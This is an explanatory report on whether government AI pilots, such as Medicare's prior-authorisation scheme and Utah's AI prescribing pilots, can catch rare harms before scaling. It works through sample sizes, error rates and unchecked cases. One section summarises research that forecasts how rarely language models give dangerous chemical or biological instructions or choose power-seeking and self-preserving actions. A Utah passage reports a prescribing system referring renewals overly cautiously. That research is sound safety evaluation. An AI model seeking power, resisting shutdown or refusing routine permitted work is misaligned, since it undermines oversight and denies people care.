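# Whether government AI pilot evaluations detect safety failures before systems scale

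## What a government AI pilot is and what it can be asked to show

Governments usually try an AI system on part of a welfare, policing or health care service before extending it to the whole. In January 2026 the US government began one such trial in Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers people over 65. Doctors in six states now need advance approval for certain treatments, and the private contractors who review their requests may use AI. Over the first six months, patients in those states received 15% fewer epidural steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to the Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The lead researcher, Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota, said the team could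 not yet tell whether the missing care had been wasteful or necessary.

An official deciding whether to take that scheme nationwide would want the answer first. Agencies, auditors and researchers publish evaluations of some of these trials. Whether an evaluation could reveal a serious harm depends on how the agency set up the trial and what it chose to count.

### From proof of concept to national service

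Officials use the word "pilot" loosely, so it helps to define each stage. A proof of concept shows that a system can do the task, usually on old or made-up data. In a shadow test, staff run the system on real cases and record its outputs, but the existing process still decides every case, so the outputs affect nobody. In a pilot, an agency uses the system on a restricted set of real cases for a limited time to help decide whether to use it more widely. It is a live pilot when the outputs can affect what happens to people. Scaling means extending the system from the pilot's cases, sites and staff to the whole service.

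Each stage exposes different faults. In a shadow test, a fraud model could wrongly flag 200 honest claimants without any of them losing a day's payment, and the evaluator could still study the errors. But caseworkers do not act on the outputs, so the test cannot show whether they would trust them too readily. A live pilot involves staff and the public, but its evidence is harder to interpret because the model's outputs affect the outcomes used to evaluate it. For example, if a patient is refused an injection and goes without it, there is no record of how well it would have worked.

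The Medicare scheme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), is a live pilot, though it is large and long for one. It covers six entire states, including Texas and Ohio, and is due to run until the end of 2031. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reported that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the scheme, has said it may add companies, regions and services in future years. Scaling could therefore begin before the pilot ends.

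### Counting errors

Many of the systems that governments pilot sort cases, for example by flagging some claims for investigation and leaving others alone. A false positive is a case the system flags wrongly, and a false negative is one it should have flagged but did not. How often each occurs depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that should be flagged.

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, of which 30 are incorrect (a base rate of 3%). The system flags 24 of the 30 incorrect claims and 97 of the 970 correct ones.

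| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Correct claims | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

An evaluator can calculate different error rates from this table. The false positive rate is the share of people wrongly flagged among those who should not be flagged, which is 97 of 970, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of wrong flags among all flags, which is 97 of 121, or 80%. The false positive share is the number of wrong flags divided by everyone in the group, which is 97 of 1,000. A minister could truthfully announce that the system leaves nine out of ten honest claimants alone, even though caseworkers find nothing wrong in four out of five of the flagged files. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because the system gets 897 of the 1,000 claims right, while one that never flagged anybody would get 970 right.

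The gap between 10% and 80% comes from the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of incorrect claims that the system finds and *f* for the false positive rate. Then:

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]

With *f* at 10% and *d* at 80%, a base rate of 3% gives the false discovery rate of 80% above. Suppose the office instead runs its pilot only on claims that its staff already find suspicious, and 30% of those are incorrect. The same system, with the same *f* and *d*, now has a false discovery rate of 23%. The office would correctly report that more than three in four flags were sound, but once it switched the system on for ordinary claims, most flags would be wrong.

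### Four conditions for catching a failure

A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong, such as wrongly flagging an honest claimant. For a pilot to catch one early, the failure must occur during the pilot, someone must notice it, someone must record it as a failure, and the finding must change the decision that follows.

Whether a failure occurs during a pilot depends partly on how many cases the pilot handles and partly on how long it runs. In the Medicare data, the drop in treatment was steepest in the first three months, and the gap between the pilot states and the rest of the country then narrowed. An evaluation that ended in March would therefore have found a larger gap than one that ended in June. Any harm to patients' health from missing a treatment may take longer to appear than either evaluation would have allowed.

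Errors are hard to notice. In the table above, a wrong flag looks like any other flag until somebody investigates, and the six missed claims are among 879 that nobody has a reason to open. The people affected often know first, but few governments have arranged to hear from them. Only 8 of 36 member countries told the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, that they had citizen feedback or complaint mechanisms for government AI (*Adopting and governing AI in government*, 2026).

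Staff can also notice a failure that the evaluation misses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 British local authorities about AI tools that transcribe and summarise their conversations. The charity CARE (2026), in its summary of the research, reported that 85 authorities were using such tools and that false warnings of suicidal thoughts had reached official care records. The councils' own evaluations concentrated on efficiency rather than on the people receiving care, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, also reported that the researchers found the evaluation frameworks limited. The interviews cannot establish how common the false warnings are, but they show that an evaluation based on hours saved could be favourable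 even in a council where staff had seen such a warning.

WISeR carried on in all six states, although CMS was writing to its contractors about faults within weeks of the launch. On February 6 it told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days against a limit of three. On March 17 it told the Washington contractor of "denial patterns that raise questions" about compliance with the programme's guidance. It demanded corrections and threatened to withhold money from the contractor in Ohio. Pressing a contractor to clear a backlog is the right response, and Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. The questionable denials are more troubling, because the contractors earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a paid claim. As safeguards, CMS requires a human clinician to review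 each denial, and the contractor forfeits its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

A pilot catches a failure only if all four conditions hold, so the chance of catching one is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each chance is 80%, the pilot catches the failure about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If any chance is zero, the pilot cannot catch it. In the invented example, the system might flag a claim from one of the 97 honest claimants, leading the office to suspend payment. Three weeks later a caseworker looks at the file, sees that the flag was wrong and restores the money. The failure has occurred and a member of staff has noticed it, but if the only code available in the case log is "reviewed, no change", the evaluator will count a completed review, and the officials who decide on scaling will never learn that the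 claimant went three weeks without income.

All four conditions can hold, as they did when Amsterdam gave up its welfare-fraud model Smart Check after a live pilot. But an evaluation that reports no serious failure doesn't by itself show that a system is safe, because a dangerous system would get the same result if its pilot missed a single condition.

### What a pilot can establish

In *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025), Bryan Wilder of Carnegie Mellon University and Angela Zhou of the University of Southern California define a pilot test as an initial, usually small deployment that assesses whether an intervention is feasible and acceptable to participants, and that reveals practical difficulties before a larger evaluation. They think pilots are essential because some problems are hard to discover any other way, and because close monitoring on a small scale limits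 the damage if the system fails unexpectedly. In their view, a good pilot team changes the system as it learns and does not commit to a fixed list of outcomes, which usually makes the data unfit for firm conclusions about effectiveness. They want authors to claim only whether the system proved feasible, what obstacles came up, and what the team will change next.

Someone who wants to claim that a system had an effect needs a stronger design, usually a randomised trial, in which chance decides who is exposed to the system. Wilder and Zhou ask researchers to register their outcomes and analysis in advance, work out how large an effect their sample could detect, and justify the outcomes they measure, particularly when these are simply what a digital platform happens to record. An agency that cannot randomise should at least estimate what would have happened without the system, because a before-and-after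 comparison alone can get even the direction of the effect wrong. In their illustration, results improve after launch, but the system has made them worse than they would have been if the service had continued its earlier trend of improvement.

The Medicare study meets much of this standard, since the researchers had comparison states and two years of earlier records. But their outcome, a count of injections, does not show harm because it does not distinguish patients who needed an injection from those who did not. A sound comparison is therefore not enough to detect harm, and most pilots lack even that if they follow the pattern Wilder and Zhou describe.

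Their position paper is written for machine-learning researchers and does not survey government pilots. Pilots are also better suited to detecting safety failures than to measuring effectiveness. Estimating an average effect takes many cases, but one honest claimant losing a payment proves that this kind of failure can happen. A small, loosely designed pilot can therefore show that a failure happens, but it is poor evidence that a failure does not happen, or of how often it does.

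Governments ask more of pilots than this. A witness from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) told the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, that "you want to run pilots, work out what works and then scale them". Wilder and Zhou's sequence requires a larger evaluation after the pilot, before anyone claims that the system works. The witness's sequence omits that evaluation, so the decision to scale rests on the pilot alone.

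### How much evaluation takes place

In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the Public Accounts Committee concluded that DSIT had "no systematic mechanism" for bringing together what departments learned from pilots. For a March 2024 report, the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, surveyed 87 government bodies and found that 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting it or planning to. The committee worried mainly about duplicated effort and good ideas that never spread. The gap also matters for safety, because a department that finds a fault in a summarising tool has no dependable way to warn the next department that tries one.

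The government accepted the recommendation. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), it promised a structured process for gathering lessons from its pilots, called the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, with "rigorous evaluation" and a target date of May 2026. The stated aim of the evaluation was to identify the conditions that enable successful scaling, and the wording did not include finding out which systems should stop.

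In June 2026 the Government Digital Service, the central digital team within DSIT, published an account of the programme that keeps to that aim. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* reported that departments could pilot AI successfully, but that scaling was slow and took a lot of staff and money. It named procurement, unready data and the difficulty of showing value early on as common barriers, and announced a shift towards fewer, larger projects, including a national AI tutoring programme. Its evidence of success was that AI tools in the probation service had summarised more than 150,000 meetings, and that a health service fund had supported millions of scans and helped to shorten the wait for results. It gave no figures for how many of the summaries contained mistakes or for what happened as a result. The account is a blog post, and individual projects may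 have fuller evaluations, but it is the government's own statement of what it learned from the programme, and it treats the pilots' difficulties as obstacles to growth.

Of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey, 10 (28%) reported any study measuring the financial or other impact of an AI use in government. These studies include forecasts made before a system went live as well as measurements taken afterwards, and a country needed only one to count, so the share of systems with a proper evaluation is probably far lower. Eleven countries reported audits after deployment, and 14 required a risk assessment beforehand. Half of the countries nonetheless said that they use evidence of potential savings to decide on adoption, and the OECD asks what evidence that can be. The survey answers are self-reported, cover 2023 and 2024, and do not include Germany or the United States. Some governments have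 acted since. Australia, for example, now requires an impact assessment for certain uses.

### Where the evidence comes from

The available evidence on whether pilots catch failures comes from evaluations that agencies chose to publish, audits and official inquiries, and data that journalists, researchers or campaigners extracted. Many pilots are unpublished and cannot be reviewed. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* cites a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 public-sector AI uses, 58% of them still in planning, pilot or development. When the OECD tried to follow up cases from its own earlier work, it found few updated reports on how the pilots had turned out. The share of cases recorded as in use can also depend on how they were collected. In a Latin American database that researchers built from public information, 70% of cases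 are already in use, probably because governments seldom publicise the ones that are not.

Official registers do not supply the missing information. The UK requires central departments to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use, but the Public Accounts Committee found only 125 records in 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*. Eleven mentioned fraud, and DSIT knew the register was incomplete.

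The Medicare letters became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) had already released about 1,000 pages from the same lawsuit and said they described widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm. The group criticises the programme, and its reading of the papers reflects that, but without the lawsuit outsiders would have known that treatments had dropped and had very little to explain why.

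The available evidence is biased in two directions. Agencies have reason to publish the results of pilots that went well and let bad ones lapse quietly, so published evaluations look too favourable. Auditors, reporters and litigants look where they suspect trouble, so the cases known in most detail are disproportionately bad ones. This evidence can show how a failure got past a pilot, sometimes step by step, but it can't be used to estimate what fraction of government pilots miss one.

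## How many cases a pilot needs to reveal a rare harm

An agency looking for a rare harm needs enough cases for the harm to turn up during the pilot. Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and that the result in one case has no bearing on the next. Each case goes well with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* cases in the pilot go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is:

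1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system wrongly stops payments to one honest claimant in every 200 (*p* = 0.5%), a pilot with 100 honest claimants has a 39% chance of including at least one of these mistakes. With 500 honest claimants, the chance is 92%. If the mistake affects only one honest claimant in 10,000, the chance with 500 is about 5%.

If checkers recognise only a share *s* of failures, *p* in the formula becomes *sp*. If they recognise half of the wrongly stopped payments, the 500-claimant pilot's chance of catching at least one falls from 92% to 71%.

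### What a clean record rules out

An official reading a finished evaluation knows how many cases it covered and how many failures staff recorded, but not the true failure rate. When staff recorded none, the official can ask how high the rate could be without making that clean record very surprising. The usual convention is to look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

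(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A pilot with no failures in 300 cases has a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the pilot's results can't rule out a rate just under 1%.

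A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 cases. This increase is modest, so "no failures" and "one failure" are closer as evidence than they sound in a public announcement.

If the full service handles *N* cases a year, a pilot of *n* cases with no failures puts the upper bound at 3*N*/*n* failures a year. An agency that handles a million claims a year and finds no failures in 300 pilot cases has not ruled out 10,000 failures a year.

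### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah can temporarily waive some of its own rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Two companies have used these waivers to let AI prescribe medicine, and in both pilots the physicians' checks loosen in stages as the number of patients grows.

Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatments to adults in a one-year pilot that ends on October 5, 2027. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. In the second stage, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. In the third, physicians check a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the second stage as "covering 500 patients", which could mean 500 more patients or patients 101 to 500. The table below uses the smaller total, 500 patients by the end of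 that stage.

Doctronic's pilot is older and larger. Its system has handled renewals of existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs since January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed, requires physicians to review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the pharmacy receives it, and then they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

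The table shows how much a clean record would establish at the end of each fully reviewed stage. It assumes one decision per patient and reviewers who miss nothing.

| Point in the pilot | Patients reviewed so far | Highest harm rate still plausible | Chance of having missed a 1-in-200 harm | Chance of having missed a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, end of stage one | 100 | 3% | 61% | 90% |
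| Nolla, end of stage two | 500 | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| Doctronic, end of phase one | 250 | 1.2% | 29% | 78% |
| Doctronic, end of phase two | 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.2% | 29% |

Nolla's app could therefore start prescribing without prior approval while a harm to one patient in 40 (2.5%) remained plausible. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because the pilot excludes oral medicines and severe acne, and the app can only choose among treatments approved in advance. The 400 patients in the second stage, taken alone, would lower the upper bound on the rate of harm to 0.75%.

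Doctronic's totals are better, but its drug list is much more varied and includes blood thinners, antidepressants and insulin-free diabetes treatments. The American College of Physicians said in a joint letter to the state medical board that a renewal may require laboratory monitoring, a check for interactions or a reassessment of a worsening condition. Those needs differ from drug to drug. If 1,250 patients were spread evenly over 190 drugs, each drug would have six or seven patients, and seven cases without a failure would leave a 35% failure rate plausible for that drug. In practice, more patients take the popular drugs, so there will be much more evidence about a common blood-pressure tablet and almost none about the rarer drugs.

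The agreement counts 250 patients in total, as does Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarises a commentary by the health-law scholar Michelle Mello. But Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), relaying a Politico report, said that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so that would mean at least 2,250 reviews before any automation, with a bound of 1.2% for every class.

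The second discrepancy is in phase two. The agreement calls for a review of every case, but the company will sample 10%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Reviewing all 1,000 patients' renewals would give a 99% chance of encountering a 1-in-200 harm at least once, compared with 39% for reviewing 100 of them.

### What the Utah results can support

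About three months into the Doctronic pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The page also warned against drawing firm conclusions so early. That caution was right, because even if all 250 phase-one patients had gone through the system by then, the absence of reports would have been compatible with serious harm to one patient in 100.

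The state later released five months of results. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

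These figures are encouraging for a new system, but they describe common disagreements, which could easily include a rare harm. If neither physician endorsed 3% of the renewals, a dangerous error in one renewal out of 200 would account for only a sixth of that 3%. Utah did look at how serious the disagreements were. Its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, described the risk levels as generally mild and reported that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other. Nolla's claim that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its app's recommendations could also obscure a rare harm, because an agreement rate counts a harmful prescription the same as a slightly different choice of cream.

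Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every refill. That review protects patients in phase one, but it is little evidence of safety in phase three, when the safety of most renewals will depend on the system alone. The state promised in the letter that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on, but the agreement lists measures, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, without setting a passing score. To rule out a serious error rate above 0.5%, the state would need 600 cases without a serious error, more than twice the number of cases in phase one.

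In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing all refill orders and that the company expected to move soon to full automation. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious. The state said it was in no hurry for this. If the company retunes the system, the count of clean cases should restart for the affected kinds of request, because the earlier system would have referred those requests to a physician. The table adds the 250 patients of phase one to the 1,000 of phase two, which is fair only if the system stays the same.

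Once physicians check only a sample of renewals, how soon they find a harmful one depends on the share they check. If they check 5%, the first harmful renewal they find will be, on average, the 20th harmful one to reach a pharmacy. If they check 10%, it will be the tenth. If physicians in the 52-week Nolla pilot checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would need 150 weeks to check the 3,000 that give a 95% chance of finding a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions.

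There are other safeguards besides sampling. Pharmacists can refer any Doctronic renewal to a physician, patients can ask for a physician, and the company has to report complaints and any bad outcomes it learns of. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), provides for outside auditors and statistical validation, and Utah has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic. Auditors can correct mistaken judgements about cases in the record but can't add cases that didn't occur in the pilot.

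### Comparing two groups

An agency often wants to know whether a system makes more mistakes with one group of people than with another. Answering that takes far more cases than finding a single mistake, because the system will make some mistakes with both groups and chance alone will make the rates differ.

The agency has to choose two numbers in advance. One is how often it will accept a false alarm, meaning an apparent difference when the true rates are equal, and the usual choice is 5%. The other is the power of the comparison, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, and the usual choice is 80%. For true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

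*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference between the rates.

Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants in one group and 4% in another. The bracketed terms add up to 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058, and the squared gap is 0.0004. Dividing the first by the second gives 145, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 1,140 honest claimants in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller differences require many more cases. Distinguishing 2% from 3% takes about 3,800 honest claimants in each group.

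Few pilots have two equal groups. In a pilot of 1,600 honest claimants, roughly the number of applications in Amsterdam's live trial of Smart Check, a minority that makes up 5% of claimants would have 80 people. If the model wrongly flags 4% of the minority, twice the majority's rate of 2%, it would flag about three of those 80. A standard test would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference. There is also roughly a one-in-six chance that the model wrongly flags no more than one of the 80. The evaluation would then report a rate of 1.25% or less for the minority, below the majority's 2%, and a reader would conclude that the system, if anything, favored the minority.

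Adding more people from the majority hardly helps, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 80 people in the minority. To reach 80% power, the pilot would need about 770 honest claimants from the minority. If they make up 5% of the total, the pilot would need about 15,500 people, unless the agency recruits the minority at more than its share of the caseload.

A finding of "no statistically significant difference" between groups of 1,520 and 80 is therefore weak evidence that the groups are alike. It would be more useful to publish the range of differences consistent with the data, which in this example would include a doubling.

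### Cases that resemble each other

All of these calculations treat each case as a separate piece of evidence. But one caseworker may accept nearly every flag while another questions most of them, so 80 cases from the first caseworker reveal more about that person's habits than about the service. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if cases handled by the same caseworker are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all turn out the same way.

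With *m* cases per caseworker, the design effect is:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated cases that would carry as much information. If 20 caseworkers handle 80 cases each and *ρ* is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.05 = 4.95, so the 1,600 cases carry about as much information as 320 unrelated ones. If none of the cases shows the harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.9% on the harm rate, compared with 0.19% if all 1,600 cases were unrelated.

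Even a correlation of 0.05 substantially reduces the effective sample, because it is multiplied by 79, one less than the number of cases per caseworker. An agency therefore gains more by adding caseworkers than by giving the existing ones more files. Spreading the 1,600 cases over 80 caseworkers, at 20 each, would reduce the design effect to 1.95 and raise the effective sample to about 820.

Differences between caseworkers distort a comparison of two groups less if every caseworker handles people from both, because a strict caseworker then raises both groups' rates. The distortion is greatest when each group has its own office, as can happen when a city runs a pilot in two neighbourhoods, because a difference between the groups may then come from how the two offices are managed.

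Prescriptions for the same patient can also form a cluster. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many users return almost at once for a second or third prescription. If the system has misunderstood someone's medical history, it may repeat the error in every renewal for that person. If 250 prescriptions came from 125 patients with two each, and *ρ* were 0.5, the effective sample would be 167. The agreement partly avoids this problem by counting patients rather than prescriptions.

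Errors also cluster by type of case more in software than in human offices. A program may get the same kind of case wrong every time, such as claimants with two part-time employers. If one claimant in 500 fits that description, a random sample of 1,600 will probably include about three. A pilot in one district may include none, however many cases it handles, and finding no errors there would not show whether the program handles such claimants correctly.

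### Forecasting failures too rare for the sample

For some AI systems, an evaluator can learn more from each case than whether the system passed or failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) showed how to do this for language models, the systems behind chatbots and automatic summaries. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to use a few hundred or thousand test queries to predict whether a model would misbehave when it received many times more.

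A language model can answer the same query differently each time, and their method relies on this. A query that gets a safe answer on the first attempt might get a dangerous one on the thousandth. They call the chance of a bad answer to a query its elicitation probability. If query *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ*, the chance of at least one bad answer across *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). This reduces to the formula at the start of this section when all the probabilities are equal.

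Test queries seldom have the same probability of eliciting a harmful response, and a few unusual ones often account for most of the risk. The evaluator measures this probability, *p*, for every test query, takes the ten highest values and converts each to a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with outliers such as record floods, gives reason to expect that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The evaluator fits a line to these scores and extends it to the number of queries in the full deployment.

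A hypothetical example shows what the straight line implies. Suppose a council tests a tool that summarises social workers' meetings, and looks for false warnings of suicidal thoughts. The riskiest of 100 meetings has a 1% chance of producing a false warning each time the tool summarises it, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 3.2% chance. These chances are 10⁻² and 10⁻¹·⁵, so the exponent shrank to three-quarters of its size when the number of meetings grew tenfold. The method predicts that it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase, which gives about 7.5% for the riskiest of 10,000 meetings and 14% for the riskiest of 100,000. The council would therefore expect that, among 100,000 meetings, there would be some that the tool gets wrong about one time in seven, even though its tests included no meeting with a risk that high.

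Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, using queries for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings for the riskiest query, 72% were. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad output in the whole deployment. Those forecasts, when made from 1,000 test queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the extremes.

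A factor of 20 is a large error when budgeting for compensation, but an estimate that rough can still distinguish a failure that will probably never happen from one that will happen every week. The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate gives false comfort. For the riskiest query, the method's estimates were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

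Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which researchers can read directly from the model's internal probabilities. In a more realistic version, the researchers drew 100 to 500 answers to each query and searched them for telltale words. The forecasts were right three times out of four about whether some query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time. Another experiment tested whether any of 100,000 sets of instructions would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. The method also worked in this experiment, though it used artificial multiple-choice questions.

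The method assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the later ones. The paper does not cover what happens when that population changes, and its largest deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. The line is fitted to ten points, so an unlucky test set can change its slope.

A public service could use this approach if its system's outputs vary and staff can run it repeatedly on the same input without affecting anyone. The approach suits tools that summarise meetings, draft letters or answer questions from the public, especially in a shadow test. Agencies also need an automatic checker to recognise the failure, since 500 summaries of each of 1,000 meetings makes half a million to check. The checker must be very accurate. If it wrongly reports a false warning in 1% of sound summaries, those errors will far outnumber the summaries that do contain one when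 the true rate is much lower than 1%.

Running the same case repeatedly does not help with a conventional fraud model that gives the same claim the same score every time. Finding out whether its flag is wrong requires investigating the claimant. Repeated runs also cannot reveal harms that arise after the output. An evaluator might estimate how often Nolla's app would choose an unsuitable cream for a given photograph, but not how the patient's skin would react or whether a tired physician would have noticed the error.

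Evaluators can also search for rare failures by giving a system difficult or hostile inputs. Outside testers did this with Doctronic's system and found potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged harm to typical users unlikely. This kind of testing can reveal a failure that thousands of ordinary cases would miss. But Jones and colleagues note that testers can also find failures too unusual ever to occur in practice, and miss real ones by searching in the wrong place. The testing also doesn't provide an estimate of how often a failure will happen.

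### What small pilots do well

A small pilot can still reveal common failures. If a system fails in one case out of ten, 29 cases give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a team can get through 29 cases in an afternoon. If it fails in one case out of 20, the same chance takes 59 cases. Failures this common are often the ones that make a system unusable, so it would be foolish to spend a year on thousands of cases before looking for them.

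In Doctronic's pilot, the system's excessive caution affected about 9% of all requests. A failure that frequent has a 93% chance of appearing within the first 30 requests, and the state and the company learned about it early, while a physician was still reviewing every decision. By the time of the board meeting, the state had also removed one drug from the list and clarified the process for certain others.

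The objection fails only when an agency uses the same small pilot as evidence about rare harms. How rare a harm has to be before officials can ignore it depends on how it affects people. One wasted letter in 200 cases is a nuisance, but dangerous prescriptions at the same rate would be a scandal. A pilot of 100 cases would probably miss either error.

A staged design such as Utah's can serve both purposes if the close checks last long enough. Ruling out a 1-in-1,000 harm takes about 3,000 cases without that harm. If each renewal takes five minutes to review, one physician would need 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. That is a small expense for a system that its makers hope to extend to more drugs and other states.

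## How a pilot finds out which outputs were wrong

The Utah calculations assumed that the physicians who reviewed prescriptions caught every mistake. Reviewers do miss mistakes, and in many services nobody reviews most of the outputs. To score a system, an evaluator needs ground truth, which is an independent judgement of the right answer in each case.

### Choosing a judge and a standard

Suppose a council tests a tool that summarises interviews with benefit claimants. The evaluator must first decide who will judge the summaries. The caseworkers who use them are the cheapest judges, but they are busy and may never open the full transcript. An engineer can check that names and dates match the transcript, but a benefits specialist is more likely to notice when a summary leaves out a claimant's second job, which could change the award.

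The evaluator also decides whether the judge is blind, meaning that they write down their own answer before seeing the system's. A judge who has just read a fluent summary may skim the transcript for confirmation and overlook what the summary left out. In Utah, physicians reviewed renewals that the system had already recommended, so their 91% agreement rate may be higher than if they had decided from the patient's record alone.

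The judge then needs something to compare the output with. Checking a summary against the transcript finds the tool's mistakes, but an accurate summary of a badly interpreted interview is still wrong about the claimant. Checking the final decision covers the whole service, but it misses the tool's errors when a caseworker reaches the right decision despite a bad summary.

For some outputs, it also takes a long time to find out whether they were wrong. Staff can check a claimant's income against a payslip the same afternoon, but a tribunal may not overturn a refusal until long after the evaluation is published.

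When errors are rare, a human judge, like an automatic checker, can flag more sound outputs than faulty ones. If 20 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, a judge who catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones would report about 36 faulty summaries, nearly double the true number.

### Cases that nobody checks

In a typical fraud pilot, staff investigate the claims that the system flags and pay the rest, so they find out whether the system was right only for the flagged claims. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's output determines which cases get a label of right or wrong.

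The invented benefits office described earlier received 1,000 claims and flagged 121, of which 24 were incorrect. The table shows two situations that would look identical to the office's staff.

| | What staff know | If the system misses few | If the system misses many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and incorrect | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Flagged but correct | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Unflagged but incorrect | Unknown | 6 | 96 |
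| Unflagged and correct | Unknown | 873 | 783 |
| Share of incorrect claims missed | Unknown | 20% | 80% |

The office finds 24 incorrect claims and investigates 97 honest people whether the system misses a fifth of the incorrect claims or four-fifths. Studying the 121 investigated files more closely won't show what share it misses. Neither will a larger pilot, because even one with 100,000 claims would have no record of whether the uninvestigated claims were correct.

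When a pilot leaves some outputs unchecked, evaluators can miss lost money in a fraud system and harm to people in a system that turns them away. For example, if a tool screens applications for emergency housing and staff look only at the ones it passes, a wrongly rejected family will appear in the data as a correct rejection.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

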